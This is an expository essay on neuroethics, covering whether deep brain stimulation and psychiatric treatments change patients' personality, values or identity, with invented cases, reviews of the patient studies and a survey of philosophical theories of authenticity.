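# Personality and value change from deep brain stimulation and psychiatric treatment

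## What treatment can change, and the terms used to judge it

Some medical treatments change what a patient feels, wants or cares about, as well as the symptom they are meant to treat. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), for example, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver an adjustable current to a chosen region of the brain, most often to relieve the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. Some patients become impulsive or lose interest in things afterwards. Antidepressants, psychedelic drugs taken alongside psychotherapy, and treatments for anorexia nervosa and addiction raise similar problems, though with these treatments people often hope for a change in what the patient feels or wants. Ethicists took up the subject after a few papers in the early 2000s, based on interviews with Parkinson's patients, described people who no longer recognised themselves after DBS. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying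 the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, argues that much of the debate since then has failed to distinguish between several things that a treatment might change. Three invented patients illustrate the differences.

Ruth has been depressed since the winter. Six weeks after starting antidepressants, she wakes without dread and laughs at the radio. She still mostly wants to see her grandchildren and keep the garden going, and she would describe what matters in life the same way as before.

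Daniel is treated with DBS for a Parkinson's tremor. His hands become steady, and within a month he is betting online at two in the morning. He thinks gambling is a stupid waste of money, and he wishes the urge would go away.

Mei has anorexia nervosa. For three years she believed that being thin mattered more than her friends or her degree. After a long treatment, she believes that they matter more than being thin, and thinks she was wrong before.

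Ruth's mood, the background feeling of her daily life, has changed. Daniel has a new desire to gamble, but he also wants not to want to gamble. Philosophers call a desire about a desire a second-order desire. Personality means a person's lasting patterns of feeling, thinking and acting, and each such pattern is a trait. If Daniel had always been careful and then acted on impulse for years, with money, in traffic and at the dinner table, his family would say his personality had changed. One month of betting is not yet a trait, which is partly why personality change is hard to establish soon after an operation.

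The change in Mei is to a value rather than a desire. Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, define valuing something as thinking that it matters, whether or not one wants it. A person can want something while believing it unimportant, or while wishing not to want it, as Daniel does, but valuing it requires judging that it matters. Values also serve as reasons. In an example from the same paper, someone who dislikes the trip to the clinic for a flu vaccination can justify going by citing their judgment that the health of their household and neighbours matters more. Harcarik and colleagues add that values are usually stable and tend to change gradually, a piece at a time. A value that reverses within weeks of a treatment therefore deserves a closer look, though speed alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong, since people sometimes revise their values quickly after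 a bereavement or the birth of a child.

Real patients are harder to classify than these three. A low mood can cut someone off from things she still values. When treatment lifts it, her values may appear to have changed, when she has only reconnected with values she already had.

### Side effect or aim

Daniel's doctors did not intend his treatment to make him gamble. Pugh discusses a similar published case, in which an elderly man developed aggressive hypersexuality after surgeons stimulated his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain and the most common DBS target in Parkinson's disease. Once he had satisfied the urge, he returned to his normal self and admitted that he could not control it. Mei's doctors, by contrast, want her to lose the wish to starve. They would consider the treatment a failure if she gained weight but still believed that thinness was worth dying for.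 Psychiatric DBS can have a similar purpose, because doctors may be using it to treat a disturbance of emotion or motivation.

The distinction affects how one argues about a change. Doctor and patient can weigh a side effect against the benefits, as they would nausea or weight gain. An intended change is itself the supposed benefit, so pointing out that the patient is different afterwards is not enough to make an objection. But the patient may not see the change as a benefit. Mei, at her most ill, may see no good in what her doctors are aiming at, whereas Daniel agreed to surgery to get the steadier hands he already wanted. The labels also don't settle whether a change is welcome, since a patient may like a side effect and resent an intended change.

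Pugh gives more weight to a further distinction, between changes in behaviour and changes in the values by which a patient judges that behaviour. Daniel's gambling may ruin him, but he can still decide with his neurologist whether steady hands are worth it, using the same standards he had before the operation. If the stimulation had instead made him think gambling the best thing in life, he would be judging it by standards it had given him. DBS goes on for years and the patient must agree to repeated adjustments, so the problem would recur at every clinic visit.

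The evidence Pugh reviews on how often this happens is thin but fairly reassuring. Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed people who had DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and the patients described changed behaviour without any apparent change in their fundamental values. Some thought that being able to do more had changed them as a person, while others thought a person changes only when their whole outlook on life does, and that theirs hadn't.

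### The same person, or a different one

Patients and families often tell a doctor that the patient has become a different person. Taken literally, that would mean that the person who signed the consent form no longer exists and someone else has come home from hospital. Numerical identity is the philosophical term for being one and the same individual at two different times. Derek Parfit, whose account of it is the most discussed in the literature on DBS, contrasts it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with qualitative identity, which is exact likeness. Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike and still be two balls. If one of them is painted red, it looks different but is still the same ball. When we say that a man is no longer the same person since his accident, we usually mean that the same man now has a different character.

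Many moral and practical judgments depend on numerical identity. It seems fair to blame someone for a past act only if he is the person who did it, and each of us has a special concern for the one future person who will be us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) opens with these two examples. If Daniel did not survive his operation, his gambling debts belong to someone else.

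Parfit's account of what it would take for him not to survive it starts from direct psychological connections. A person has such a connection to his earlier self when he remembers an earlier experience, carries out an earlier intention, or still has a belief, a desire or some other psychological feature. Connectedness comes in degrees, because there may be thousands of these connections between a person today and a person yesterday, or only one. Parfit admits that no precise line marks how many are enough, but he holds that it is enough if a person keeps at least half as many connections over a given day as almost every real person keeps from each day to the next. He calls this strong connectedness.

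Identity can't consist in strong connectedness alone, because identity is transitive: if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Strong connectedness isn't transitive, since most people are strongly connected from each day to the next but have few direct links to themselves twenty years ago. Parfit therefore requires overlapping chains of strong connectedness, with each link covering a day, and calls this psychological continuity. Under the psychological criterion he sets out, a person today is the same as some past person if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is also continuous with that past person.

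Parfit speaks of several thousand connections over a day. If N is 4,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the operation would break the chain only if it left Daniel with fewer than 2,000 connections to the day before. A new urge to gamble adds a desire without removing any connections. If the current also wiped out 200 old habits, cautions and preferences overnight, he would keep 3,800 connections, including his memories of his wedding, his English, his belief that gambling is stupid and his plan to visit his daughter on Sunday. The next morning he is again compared with the day before, when he already had the new urge, so the urge now counts as a connection. A change spread over weeks is even less of a threat, because only a small part of it happens on any one day. Only a sudden and very large loss would break the chain, and Pugh finds little evidence that DBS typically has effects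 on that scale. Severe Alzheimer's disease is more likely to break it.

One version of the psychological criterion, which Parfit calls the narrow version, does seem to pose a greater threat to the identity of DBS patients. It requires continuity to have its normal cause, and it rules out continuity of character where "direct tampering with the brain" has produced radical and unwanted changes. Electrodes would seem to count as such tampering. Even so, Daniel would lose only continuity of character. His memories, beliefs and intentions would still have their ordinary causes, and they make up most of the psychological links. Parfit prefers the wider versions, which accept any reliable cause or any cause at all. He compares an abnormal cause to an artificial eye that sends signals to the optic nerve, and argues that the result is just as good as seeing, whether or not we call it seeing.

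Numerical identity is even harder to break under rival theories. Some philosophers hold that a person is a living human animal, and Daniel is plainly still the same animal. Others hold that he remains the same person as long as enough of his brain survives as the brain of a living person, and an electrode a little over a millimetre wide leaves nearly all of it in place.

This should not reassure us much. Parfit himself writes that he would rather lose his memory than have an operation that gave him an obnoxious character. His worry is clearly about the kind of person he would become, not about ceasing to exist. The philosopher Marya Schechtman calls this the characterization question, which asks which beliefs, values and desires make someone the person she is. The answer is her narrative identity, who she is according to the life story that makes sense of her traits, choices and past. Philosophers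 disagree about who gets to tell that story and what it must contain. But a story can stop making sense when a few central things change, even if thousands of minor connections remain, so DBS could plausibly disturb narrative identity without coming near Parfit's threshold. And because Daniel still exists, it makes sense to say that the change harmed *him*.

### Autonomy, authenticity and capacity

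Authenticity means living by traits, desires and values that are one's own. Theories differ on what makes these one's own, for instance on whether a person discovers a true self or creates one. None of the main theories Pugh surveys implies that a person is inauthentic just because they have changed. Mei may well say that she is herself again.

Autonomy is the ability to govern one's own life. The Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics from 1979, describes an autonomous person as someone who can deliberate about personal goals and act on the result. Bioethicists often apply the idea to single decisions, which count as autonomous if the person makes them intentionally, with enough understanding, and without controlling influences. Some add that the decision must fit the person's values. By that standard, Daniel's bets at two in the morning are not autonomous, though his decision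 the next day to ask for a change of settings may be.

Hospitals need a more modest standard that doesn't depend on settling these philosophical questions, so they use decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision for oneself. American writers often call it competence, though that word more strictly refers to a court's finding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* stresses that the verdict concerns one decision at one time, so a patient may be able to agree to a blood test but unable to weigh up brain surgery. The verdict also has to be yes or no, because somebody must have the final say. The same entry warns that the tests for capacity developed largely separately from philosophical theories of autonomy, which leaves open whether a decision that passes them is autonomous.

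Clinicians in the United States mostly use the four-abilities model to judge whether a patient has the capacity to consent to treatment. Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients’ Competence to Consent to Treatment*, illustrates it with a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and a gangrenous foot ulcer. Her surgeons recommend amputation below the knee. She refuses, saying she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact, but her doctor of fifteen years thinks she has grown confused and perhaps depressed. To have capacity, she must be able to communicate a choice. She must understand the information, which the doctor can check by asking her to explain the ulcer and the operation in her own words. She must appreciate that it applies to her, including the likelihood that she will die without surgery. She must also be able to compare the options and explain why she prefers one. If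 she can do all this, the decision is hers, even if she has depression or mild dementia.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a second patient with gangrene. She can repeat what the surgeons have told her, but she talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. She may lack appreciation, because she doesn't believe that the facts apply to her. Both women want to keep their feet, and they differ only in how they reach their decisions.

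Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person is unable to make a decision if he cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate the decision. Retaining the information for a short time can be enough. The drafters deliberately left out the word "appreciation", but the English judgments analysed in *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* still relied on the concept. The ability to apply information to oneself was the most common kind of reason they gave for a finding about capacity.

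Both tests avoid judging the content of a patient's values. Appelbaum writes that patients have the right to make "unreasonable" choices, and that an assessor should examine how a patient decides without judging the decision itself. Section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* forbids treating someone as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise, and the government's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* extend the protection to irrational and eccentric decisions. This is partly because doctors used to infer incapacity from a patient's refusal of their advice alone, so they could not recognize a competent refusal by a Jehovah's Witness who declined blood or a dialysis patient who no longer wanted treatment.

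The tests may not be neutral in practice. Appelbaum defends a sliding scale, on which a patient must perform better when the likely consequences of her choice are graver, so someone has to decide which consequences are grave. Hass, in *The values and rules of capacity assessments*, goes further and argues that no assessor can avoid judging the values behind a decision, so it is wrong to present the four-abilities model as neutral. Assessors also disagree. In a study that Appelbaum cites, five doctors rated videotaped assessments and agreed little more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Giving doctors explicit legal criteria raised the figure to 0.46, but the outcome of a close case could still depend on which doctor assesses the patient.

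Even a perfectly reliable assessor could not settle Mei's case with these tests. She might pass either one while she is refusing treatment, since she can explain the risks and say why thinness is worth them to her, and pass again a year later when she is glad that somebody treated her. Assessors use the tests to check whether a patient can apply the values she has that day. The results don't show whether the illness or the treatment produced those values, or which of her two opinions should prevail. Every treatment that changes people in these ways raises two questions in some form. Is the changed person still living by their own values? And whose judgment of the change counts: the patient's beforehand, the patient's afterwards, or that of the people around them?

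## How deep brain stimulation works and how often it changes personality

How urgent these questions are for someone like Daniel depends on how often DBS changes people and whether the current causes the changes. Researchers have disagreed about both for twenty years, partly because a DBS patient goes through several things at once: brain surgery, constant stimulation, a cut in medication and, with luck, a rapid recovery from symptoms that may have lasted for years.

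### The operation and the current

The surgeon plans a route on brain scans, drills a small hole in the skull and guides a thin lead to the target. Most Parkinson's patients have a lead on each side of the brain, with several metal contacts near its tip. A wire under the skin connects each lead to a pulse generator, a battery-powered device like a heart pacemaker, which usually sits below the collarbone. A clinician programmes the generator from outside the body, choosing which contacts deliver current and setting the strength, length and rate of the pulses. For Parkinson's disease the rate is typically about 130 pulses a second. Finding good settings can take months of repeated visits. Over the same period the neurologist usually reduces the patient's dopamine medication, because the stimulation now relieves some of the symptoms the medication was treating.

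The subthalamic nucleus is only about a centimetre long. Surgeons aim for its upper, outer part, which belongs to the circuits that control movement. The other parts connect with areas involved in planning, emotion and motivation. If a lead lies a millimetre or two off target, or a clinician turns up the current to control a stubborn tremor, the current can spread into these parts, and the patient may become elated, irritable or impulsive. Such a spread would be the simplest explanation of Daniel's gambling.

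Newer leads have segmented contacts, which let a clinician steer the current in one direction. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, suggest using these leads to test the explanation. If Daniel's urge comes from tissue next to the target, steering the current away from that tissue should weaken the urge and leave his hands steady. If it comes from the target itself, the urge and the steadiness should increase or decrease together.

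Nobody fully understands why the pulses relieve symptoms. High-frequency stimulation eases tremor much as destroying the same tissue does, so doctors at first assumed that it silenced the cells. But it also changes how cells fire and release neurotransmitters, both near the electrode and in distant circuits, and over time it may alter the connections between them. Inserting the electrode has effects of its own. Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues wrote in *I Miss Being Me* (2017) that they knew of no neurobiological study claiming to predict personality changes from DBS alone.

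### What patients say about themselves

Two French papers of 2006 did much to start the debate. Yves Agid and colleagues asked in their title whether "the doctor is happy, the patient less so", and Michael Schüpbach and colleagues wrote of a distressed mind in a repaired body. Their patients moved better after surgery, but some had trouble at home, at work or with their self-image. One said she felt like "an electric doll". Agid's team blamed the difficulty of fitting back into a family and a job, and did not think the operation had directly changed their patients' personalities.

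Recent work still shows some gap between physical and psychological improvement. In *Triple perspective*, a 2025 study, patients, caregivers and neurologists all put physical improvement six months after DBS above 75 per cent, but psychological improvement at only around 60 per cent. Some of the gap may come from patients who had no psychological problem to improve.

Gilbert and colleagues interviewed 17 Australians with Parkinson's disease one to six years after surgery. Eight described some self-estrangement, a feeling of no longer being or recognising themselves, though it often came and went. The worst affected was a woman who developed mania and attempted suicide. Her family said they grieved for the person she had been, and she wished she could pull the implant out. Another woman felt fifteen years younger and so strong that she tried to move a pool table, rupturing a disc and spending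 two months in a wheelchair. The researchers call her kind of experience restorative estrangement, because the patient regains abilities but overestimates them or loses control in some other way. It was more common than the kind the first woman had.

The eight of 17 patients (47 per cent) who reported estrangement include both a woman who attempted suicide and people who were mostly pleased with DBS. The researchers found that all eight had felt devastated by Parkinson's disease, while the four patients who had not found the disease intrusive reported no estrangement. The other five gave answers too unclear to classify. The researchers infer that people whom the illness has alienated most are the most likely to feel estranged after surgery. That may be right, but the patients described life before and after surgery in a single interview after the operation, and someone who was miserable at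 the time of the interview may have described both periods too negatively.

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) reported rather different experiences. For *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 OCD patients receiving stimulation in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Thirteen felt that they had become more themselves, four that they had not changed, and one that she had become less herself. The researchers had to sort the answers carefully, because a patient who said they had changed "totally" and one who said "not at all" might both mean that they could finally be who they were without the compulsions.

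Patients could feel more like themselves and still dislike the result. A woman whom de Haan and colleagues call Janet lost friends because she now spoke her mind, and she took less interest in other people. She disliked this, but thought it was who she really was, and that OCD had made her adjust too much to others. But several patients felt that a higher sex drive or new assertiveness did not belong to them. One said "now it's me again" after a therapist found settings that removed the unwanted sex drive.

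De Haan and colleagues deliberately chose patients with varied experiences, sometimes because a therapist had recommended them as interesting or articulate, so 13 out of 18 is not a success rate. The patients also received cognitive behavioural therapy as part of the treatment. Since OCD often starts early, many had no adult life before the illness to compare themselves with.

Neurologists already knew of one of the 18. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a 60-year-old man who suddenly came to like Cash's music after the same kind of DBS. He had mostly listened to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and some Dutch music. De Haan and colleagues, who interviewed him, call him Adrian. He estimated that he had lost 95 per cent of his compulsions, and believed he had become the man he would have been if OCD had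 not begun when he was 13. As evidence, he pointed to habits he now shared with his father. His wife was glad he suffered less, but felt he was not the man she had married. He talked to strangers in shops and didn't notice when he was annoying people. When his clinicians tried other stimulation settings, the compulsions came straight back.

The Johnny Cash story is memorable because the change was specific and nobody intended it. But a new taste in music isn't in itself a new value. The disagreement with his wife is more troubling, because each of them has reasonable grounds for a different view of who he is.

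### The dispute over the "bubble"

By 2018, ethicists had written extensively about cases like these. That year, Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viana and Christian Ineichen reviewed more than 1,535 articles to see what evidence supported this literature. They found few primary studies, meaning studies that reported directly on patients. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* (Kubu, Ford and colleagues, 2019) reports that 21 of the 64 primary studies identified personality changes after DBS. Gilbert's team judged that only eight of these provided significant evidence, and none of the eight had a control group. They concluded that the ethical debate might be a speculative bubble in need of deflating.

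Their critics mostly accepted that the evidence was thin but disputed what followed from it. *Deflating the deep brain stimulation causes personality changes bubble* (Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen, 2020) summarises the replies. In one, Snoek, de Haan and two co-authors objected that the reviewers had searched for words such as "personality", "identity" and "authenticity", which a neurologist writing up a patient's mania or disinhibition has no reason to use. They also objected that many of the 43 studies that supported no link may never have asked patients about such changes. The reviewers had also compared the 168 patients in the relevant studies with the roughly 150,000 people who had received DBS, which made personality change look extremely rare, but nobody had asked the rest about it. Snoek and her co-authors extrapolated from Gilbert's own interviews and got about 70,500 estranged patients.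 That figure is no more trustworthy than the reviewers' comparison, and neither tells us much about how common these changes are.

Snoek and her co-authors added that even a small risk can matter if the harm is serious enough. A one per cent chance of going blind would put most people off a drug more than the same chance of diarrhoea.

Pugh and colleagues conceded more to the reviewers, agreeing that personality changes seem relatively rare and that philosophers may have written so much about them because the changes raise hard questions. But they thought the main issue was whether and why such changes matter morally, whatever causes them.

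Gilbert and colleagues reply that ethicists bear some responsibility if their unfounded claims lead someone considering surgery to turn down an effective treatment. They want established, replicable data and better instruments for collecting it. They also write that prescriptions in this field must rest on "epistemic certainties". That standard is too strict, because patients have to decide now and doctors routinely warn them about uncertain risks. Gilbert and colleagues still regard unintended changes as a critical ethical concern.

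The review is a convincing criticism of ethicists who wrote as though DBS were known to change personality. It doesn't show that such changes are rare, because with so few studies we can't tell how many patients a better one would find. The imbalance remains. Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues (2025), in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, gathered 77 works from 2014 to 2024, of which 65 were reviews or opinion, ten were interview studies and two contained original quantitative data. They searched for writing on ethics, so opinion was bound to dominate, but two is still very few. One case they mention comes closer to a change of values than anything in the interviews above. A woman who had DBS for severe Tourette's syndrome was pleased to feel more normal, but her family worried that her political and religious views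 had changed.

### The Cleveland cohort

The best data so far come from the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. For *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) approached 58 consecutive Parkinson's patients whom the clinic had approved for DBS. Approaching consecutive patients avoids selecting for interesting cases. The researchers recruited 52 patients, each with a care partner, usually a spouse, and 49 pairs completed the study.

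Before surgery, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Most often these involved positive emotion, such as humour, optimism or friendliness, but patients could also name kindness, a sharp mind or athletic ability. The patient and the care partner then separately marked on a line how strongly the patient showed each characteristic, and did so again six and twelve months after surgery. The average rating from both groups rose over time.

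Merner and colleagues also looked at individual results, since a good average can hide a few people who do badly. They counted a change as meaningful if a person's rating moved by at least one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread) between the first session and the six-month visit.

| | Patients' ratings | Care partners' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful changes | 43 | 42 |
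| Gains | 38, in 23 patients | 37, in 21 patients |
| Losses | 5, in 4 patients | 5, in 4 patients |

By their own account, 27 of the 49 patients changed meaningfully, 23 of them for the better. The other four, about 8 per cent of the 49, lost some of what they had most wanted to keep. In a group this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent. The improvements did not correlate with the improvement in movement, so patients were probably not just rating themselves higher because their tremor had gone.

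These results count against the idea that DBS typically damages the traits people care about. But they don't show that DBS caused the gains, because the study had no control group of similar patients who went without surgery. Some patients may have rated themselves unusually low while waiting for brain surgery, and their ratings might have risen without it. Merner and colleagues also concede that one standard deviation is a statistical threshold that may not match what a family would notice.

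Another limit of the design, more important for this subject, is that the researchers tracked traits patients valued before surgery but didn't ask whether patients still valued them afterwards. If a man named kindness, and a year later was just as kind but no longer thought kindness important, his score would stay the same. If he had named humour, memory and energy instead, he could become much less kind without changing any of the three scores. Merner and colleagues partly covered changes in unnamed traits with a general rating of how far the patient had remained the same in thoughts, feelings and actions since the first symptom of Parkinson's disease, but that rating can't show which values changed, if any did.

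### When patients and relatives disagree

Care partners in Cleveland broadly agreed with the patients about the direction of change, but other researchers have found larger disagreements. De Haan and colleagues cite a study of 40 Parkinson's patients whose relatives described them as less thoughtful and more impulsive three months after surgery. The patients reported no such change, possibly because stimulation that made them less reflective also made them worse at noticing it.

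Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, asked 32 Parkinson's patients and their close relatives, mainly recruited in Sweden, to look back at how the patient had changed. Seventeen patients had DBS, and the other 15 had a pump that delivers levodopa, the main dopamine drug, directly into the gut. Twelve of the 17 DBS patients said they had become less extraverted, and 14 of their relatives said the patient had become more neurotic, meaning more anxious and emotionally unstable. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, while seven relatives (four, according to the paper's abstract) thought the patient had become less agreeable.

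These results are much more negative than Cleveland's, but the method tends to find change. People marked each of 44 characteristics as increased, decreased or unchanged, and Scharfenort and colleagues classed a trait as lower if its total was below zero. Someone who marked one extraversion item as decreased and the other seven as unchanged would count as less extraverted. Half of the DBS patients had started treatment at least four years earlier, which is a long time to remember accurately and long enough for Parkinson's disease to get worse.

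*Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* (Arten and Hamdan, 2025), a Brazilian study, used a standard personality questionnaire to compare 23 Parkinson's patients with DBS, 23 on medication alone and 23 healthy people. It did not include ratings from relatives. Both patient groups scored lower than the healthy group on agreeableness and conscientiousness. The DBS patients differed from those on medication alone only in extraversion, averaging 23.0 against 27.6. But the DBS patients had been ill for 17 years on average, against fewer than nine for the medication group, and nobody had tested them before surgery, so their lower extraversion may be due to the longer illness.

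### Four possible causes

The stimulation itself is the most obvious explanation, and for some changes the evidence is good. In a reply summarised by Gilbert and colleagues, Mosley and colleagues reported on ten Parkinson's patients who developed behavioural or psychiatric symptoms after DBS. The symptoms eased when clinicians adjusted the stimulation or moved the lead, and three of the patients had no psychiatric history. One of the Australian patients set off to walk to her husband, a journey that would have taken days, on the same day her clinic had turned up the current. She knew at the time that she wasn't herself and that someone could fix it.

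Almost 17 per cent of Parkinson's patients who take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine, develop a compulsive behaviour such as gambling, shopping or overeating, according to an estimate cited by Gilbert and colleagues. The behaviour tends to start soon after patients begin the drug or increase the dose, and often stops when they stop taking it. Daniel's neurologist would therefore want to check his medication as well as his stimulator settings. Cutting the dose after surgery may have the opposite effect. Dopamine drugs encourage exploration and novelty-seeking, so Scharfenort and colleagues suggest that lower doses may partly explain why their DBS patients became less extraverted. This explanation fits the Brazilian patients less well, because those with DBS were taking at least as much dopamine medication as the others.

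Parkinson's disease also changes personality in people who haven't had DBS. The Swedish pump patients had no electrode in the brain, yet ten of the 15 said they had become less conscientious and eight said they had become more neurotic, much as the DBS patients did. The pump changes the brain's supply of dopamine, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effects of the disease, but it makes it harder to attribute all the changes the two groups share to electrical stimulation.

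The remaining cause is recovery. Doctors who operated on people with epilepsy noticed that some struggled once their seizures stopped, and called this the "burden of normality". A person who has been ill for twenty years may have built a marriage around being looked after, and given up work and most of their friends. When the symptoms go, other people expect things of them again. One of the OCD patients felt alienated from a world he'd had nothing to do with for two decades, but attributed this to his situation rather than to DBS. Agid gave the same kind of explanation for the French patients.

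Researchers can't easily separate these causes. Comparing a patient with the stimulator on and off doesn't help much if the symptoms and the personality change come and go together, since either the current or the relief of symptoms could be responsible. Pugh and colleagues explain that a decisive trial would need a control group whose members started out just as ill and improved just as much, but without DBS. If only the DBS group changed in personality, the current would be the likely cause. Such a control group is nearly impossible to recruit, because most people are offered DBS only after other treatments have failed.

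They also doubt that finding the cause would be worth the trouble, because a patient who no longer recognises himself has a problem whether the stimulation or the recovery produced it, and he usually has no equally good treatment to switch to. That is a fair argument against a risky trial, but the cause still affects what clinicians can do. If the stimulation is responsible, they can change the settings. If the medication is responsible, the neurologist can change the dose. If the patient is struggling to adjust to being well, he and his family may need counselling. De Haan and colleagues warn against assuming too quickly that the trouble is one of adjustment, because a patient may then spend months learning to live with a side effect that a clinician could have reduced.

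## Theories of which desires and values are a person's own

Clinicians who know what caused a change know what they could adjust, but they still have to decide whether they should, which is harder when the patient likes the change. Suppose Graham, a 61-year-old surveyor with Parkinson's disease, has DBS for his tremor. For as long as his wife has known him, he has read the small print, kept his savings in a cash account and refused to fly. A few months after the operation, he signs up for a sailing course, then puts a third of the couple's savings into a friend's restaurant. He isn't manic and he understands the risks. The boldness began with a new stimulator setting, so his neurologist is fairly sure the stimulation caused it. Graham is delighted, but his wife wants the old setting back.

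Whether the bold Graham is authentic depends on what makes a trait or desire someone's own. Philosophers have given several answers, and a clinician could turn each into a test.

### Discovering a core self

On the self-discovery view, each of us has traits that define who we fundamentally are, whether or not we endorse them. We live authentically when we express those traits instead of hiding or suppressing them. The encyclopedia entry *Authenticity* (2014) connects this view with the Romantics, who thought that a person's inner nature was also the best guide to how to live. A clinician applying this view would ask whether a change after treatment expresses something lasting in the patient.

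To apply the test to Graham, the clinician would ask people who have known him for a long time. His wife says he was cautious for thirty years. His sister remembers a boy who dived off the pier in October, and says he became careful at seventeen, when their father went bankrupt. Stimulation has restored the real Graham if he is the boy his sister remembers, but suppressed him if he is the cautious man his wife describes. Both women may have their facts right, and the clinician can't use the test to choose between them.

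Critics doubt that any such core exists. DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, calls the idea of a true self that is independent of how a person understands and directs herself "romantic, and rather implausible". He sees no reason why a worried person must stay worried, and points out that psychotherapy often aims to make people more confident. Chris, one of his invented characters, wants to take an antidepressant to become more outgoing and stop second-guessing his decisions, and DeGrazia thinks this violates nothing in him. But unlike Graham, who only wanted steady hands, Chris wants the treatment in order to become more confident.

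Defenders of self-discovery can reply that a person's core need not be a fixed essence. Some accept that people can develop new traits by working on themselves, and discovering one's real self may even require a drastic change. On one reading of *A Christmas Carol*, the ghosts help Scrooge see that he was never a miser at heart. Karsten Witt and colleagues, whose proposal Pugh discusses, make the core easier to locate by identifying it with the attitudes that support a person's other attitudes. The clinician could then ask whether Graham's caution supported much else in his outlook, such as his trust in rules and his suspicion of friends with schemes, or was only a habit. That question is easier to answer, but she would still need to explain why the attitudes that support the most others are most his own.

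### Endorsing what one finds

Jean-Paul Sartre rejected the idea of a given self. He thought that people make themselves what they are, and that treating unchosen features as part of oneself is bad faith, a way of denying one's own freedom. Later self-creation theorists accept that people can remake themselves only within limits, but still hold that people make a trait their own by endorsing it on reflection.

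The philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed the best-known version. On his account, someone acts authentically when she acts on a desire she wholeheartedly endorses. Her endorsement is wholehearted if she has no ambivalence about it and it doesn't conflict with her other second-order attitudes. A clinician would ask Graham whether he is glad to have his new appetite for risk, and then look for reservations that would make him fail the test, such as secret shame about the savings. If he has none, he passes, regardless of where the appetite came from.

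A familiar objection is that the endorsement seems to need endorsing too. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters asks why a person who needs second-order desires to settle which first-order desires she wants doesn't also need third-order desires about those, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that a person can stop the regress by committing herself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that he compared this to checking a sum repeatedly. At some point the person settles on an answer because she has decided that further checking isn't warranted, even if she can't be certain that she would never find a mistake.

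The comparison with checking a sum is awkward in Graham's case, because a bold man stops checking sooner. Before the stimulation, Graham would have gone over the sum ten times. If the stimulation also makes him stop checking sooner, his lack of reservations may be another of its effects, and so weak evidence that the boldness is his. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's interest shifted over the years from which desires belong to a person to wholeheartedness as a kind of psychic health, desirable in itself. Graham may well be healthier for being undivided, but that wouldn't show that his boldness is authentic.

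DeGrazia's version pays more attention to where an endorsement came from. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, summarise his conditions. A project of self-creation is autonomous if:

1. the person chooses it because she prefers it;
2. she has this preference because she identifies with it and prefers to have it, or would if she thought about it;
3. her identification does not result primarily from influences that she would, on careful reflection, consider alienating.

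To be authentic, the project must also be honest, meaning that she doesn't deceive herself or others about who she is. The third condition excludes some people who would pass Frankfurt's test, such as a devoted member of a sect who would disown his devotion if he understood how the sect had produced it.

Graham did not choose to become bold, so the original change was not his project. Staying bold could be, if he refuses a change to the stimulator's setting because he prefers his new life and is glad that he prefers it. To test the third condition, the clinician could show him the records that link his boldness to the new setting. He meets the condition if he is untroubled and says that the stimulation did him a favour, but not if he recoils or tells his wife that the stimulator had nothing to do with his boldness.

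Erler and Hope (2014), in *Mental Disorder and the Concept of Authenticity*, argue that accounts of this kind fail for people with mental disorders, and that an adequate theory needs significant elements of the true-self view. Someone in serious inner conflict wants to know which of her desires are authentic so that she can decide which to endorse, so it doesn't help to tell her that whatever she endorses, carefully or wholeheartedly, will be authentic. Erler and Hope write that the question of authenticity "precedes and informs which desires the person wishes to endorse" (quoted by Pugh and colleagues).

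Graham has no such conflict, but the objection applies to him in another form. Before surgery, he would have thought carefully about owing his courage to a stimulator and hated the idea. Now he thinks about it just as carefully and doesn't mind. We can't say which of these reflections counts without already knowing which Graham is the authentic one. DeGrazia holds that questions like "who am I?" should be answered from the first-person point of view. That is a reason to put Graham's opinion above his wife's, but it doesn't help us choose between his opinions before and after surgery.

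### Judging the self at a single time

One way to avoid that choice is to consider only the present. In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Continuity over Time, and the True Self*, Nyholm and O'Neill (2016) treat the true self as a synchronic notion, meaning that one can judge it at a single time without asking how the person came to be that way. They think ethicists have worried too much about whether DBS disrupts a patient's life story and too little about whether it might benefit her real self. Even if someone who has had severe OCD for decades might be more faithful to her past by continuing to have compulsions, it seems at least as natural to say that her real self would be better off without them. Most of the OCD patients de Haan's team interviewed felt more themselves after treatment.

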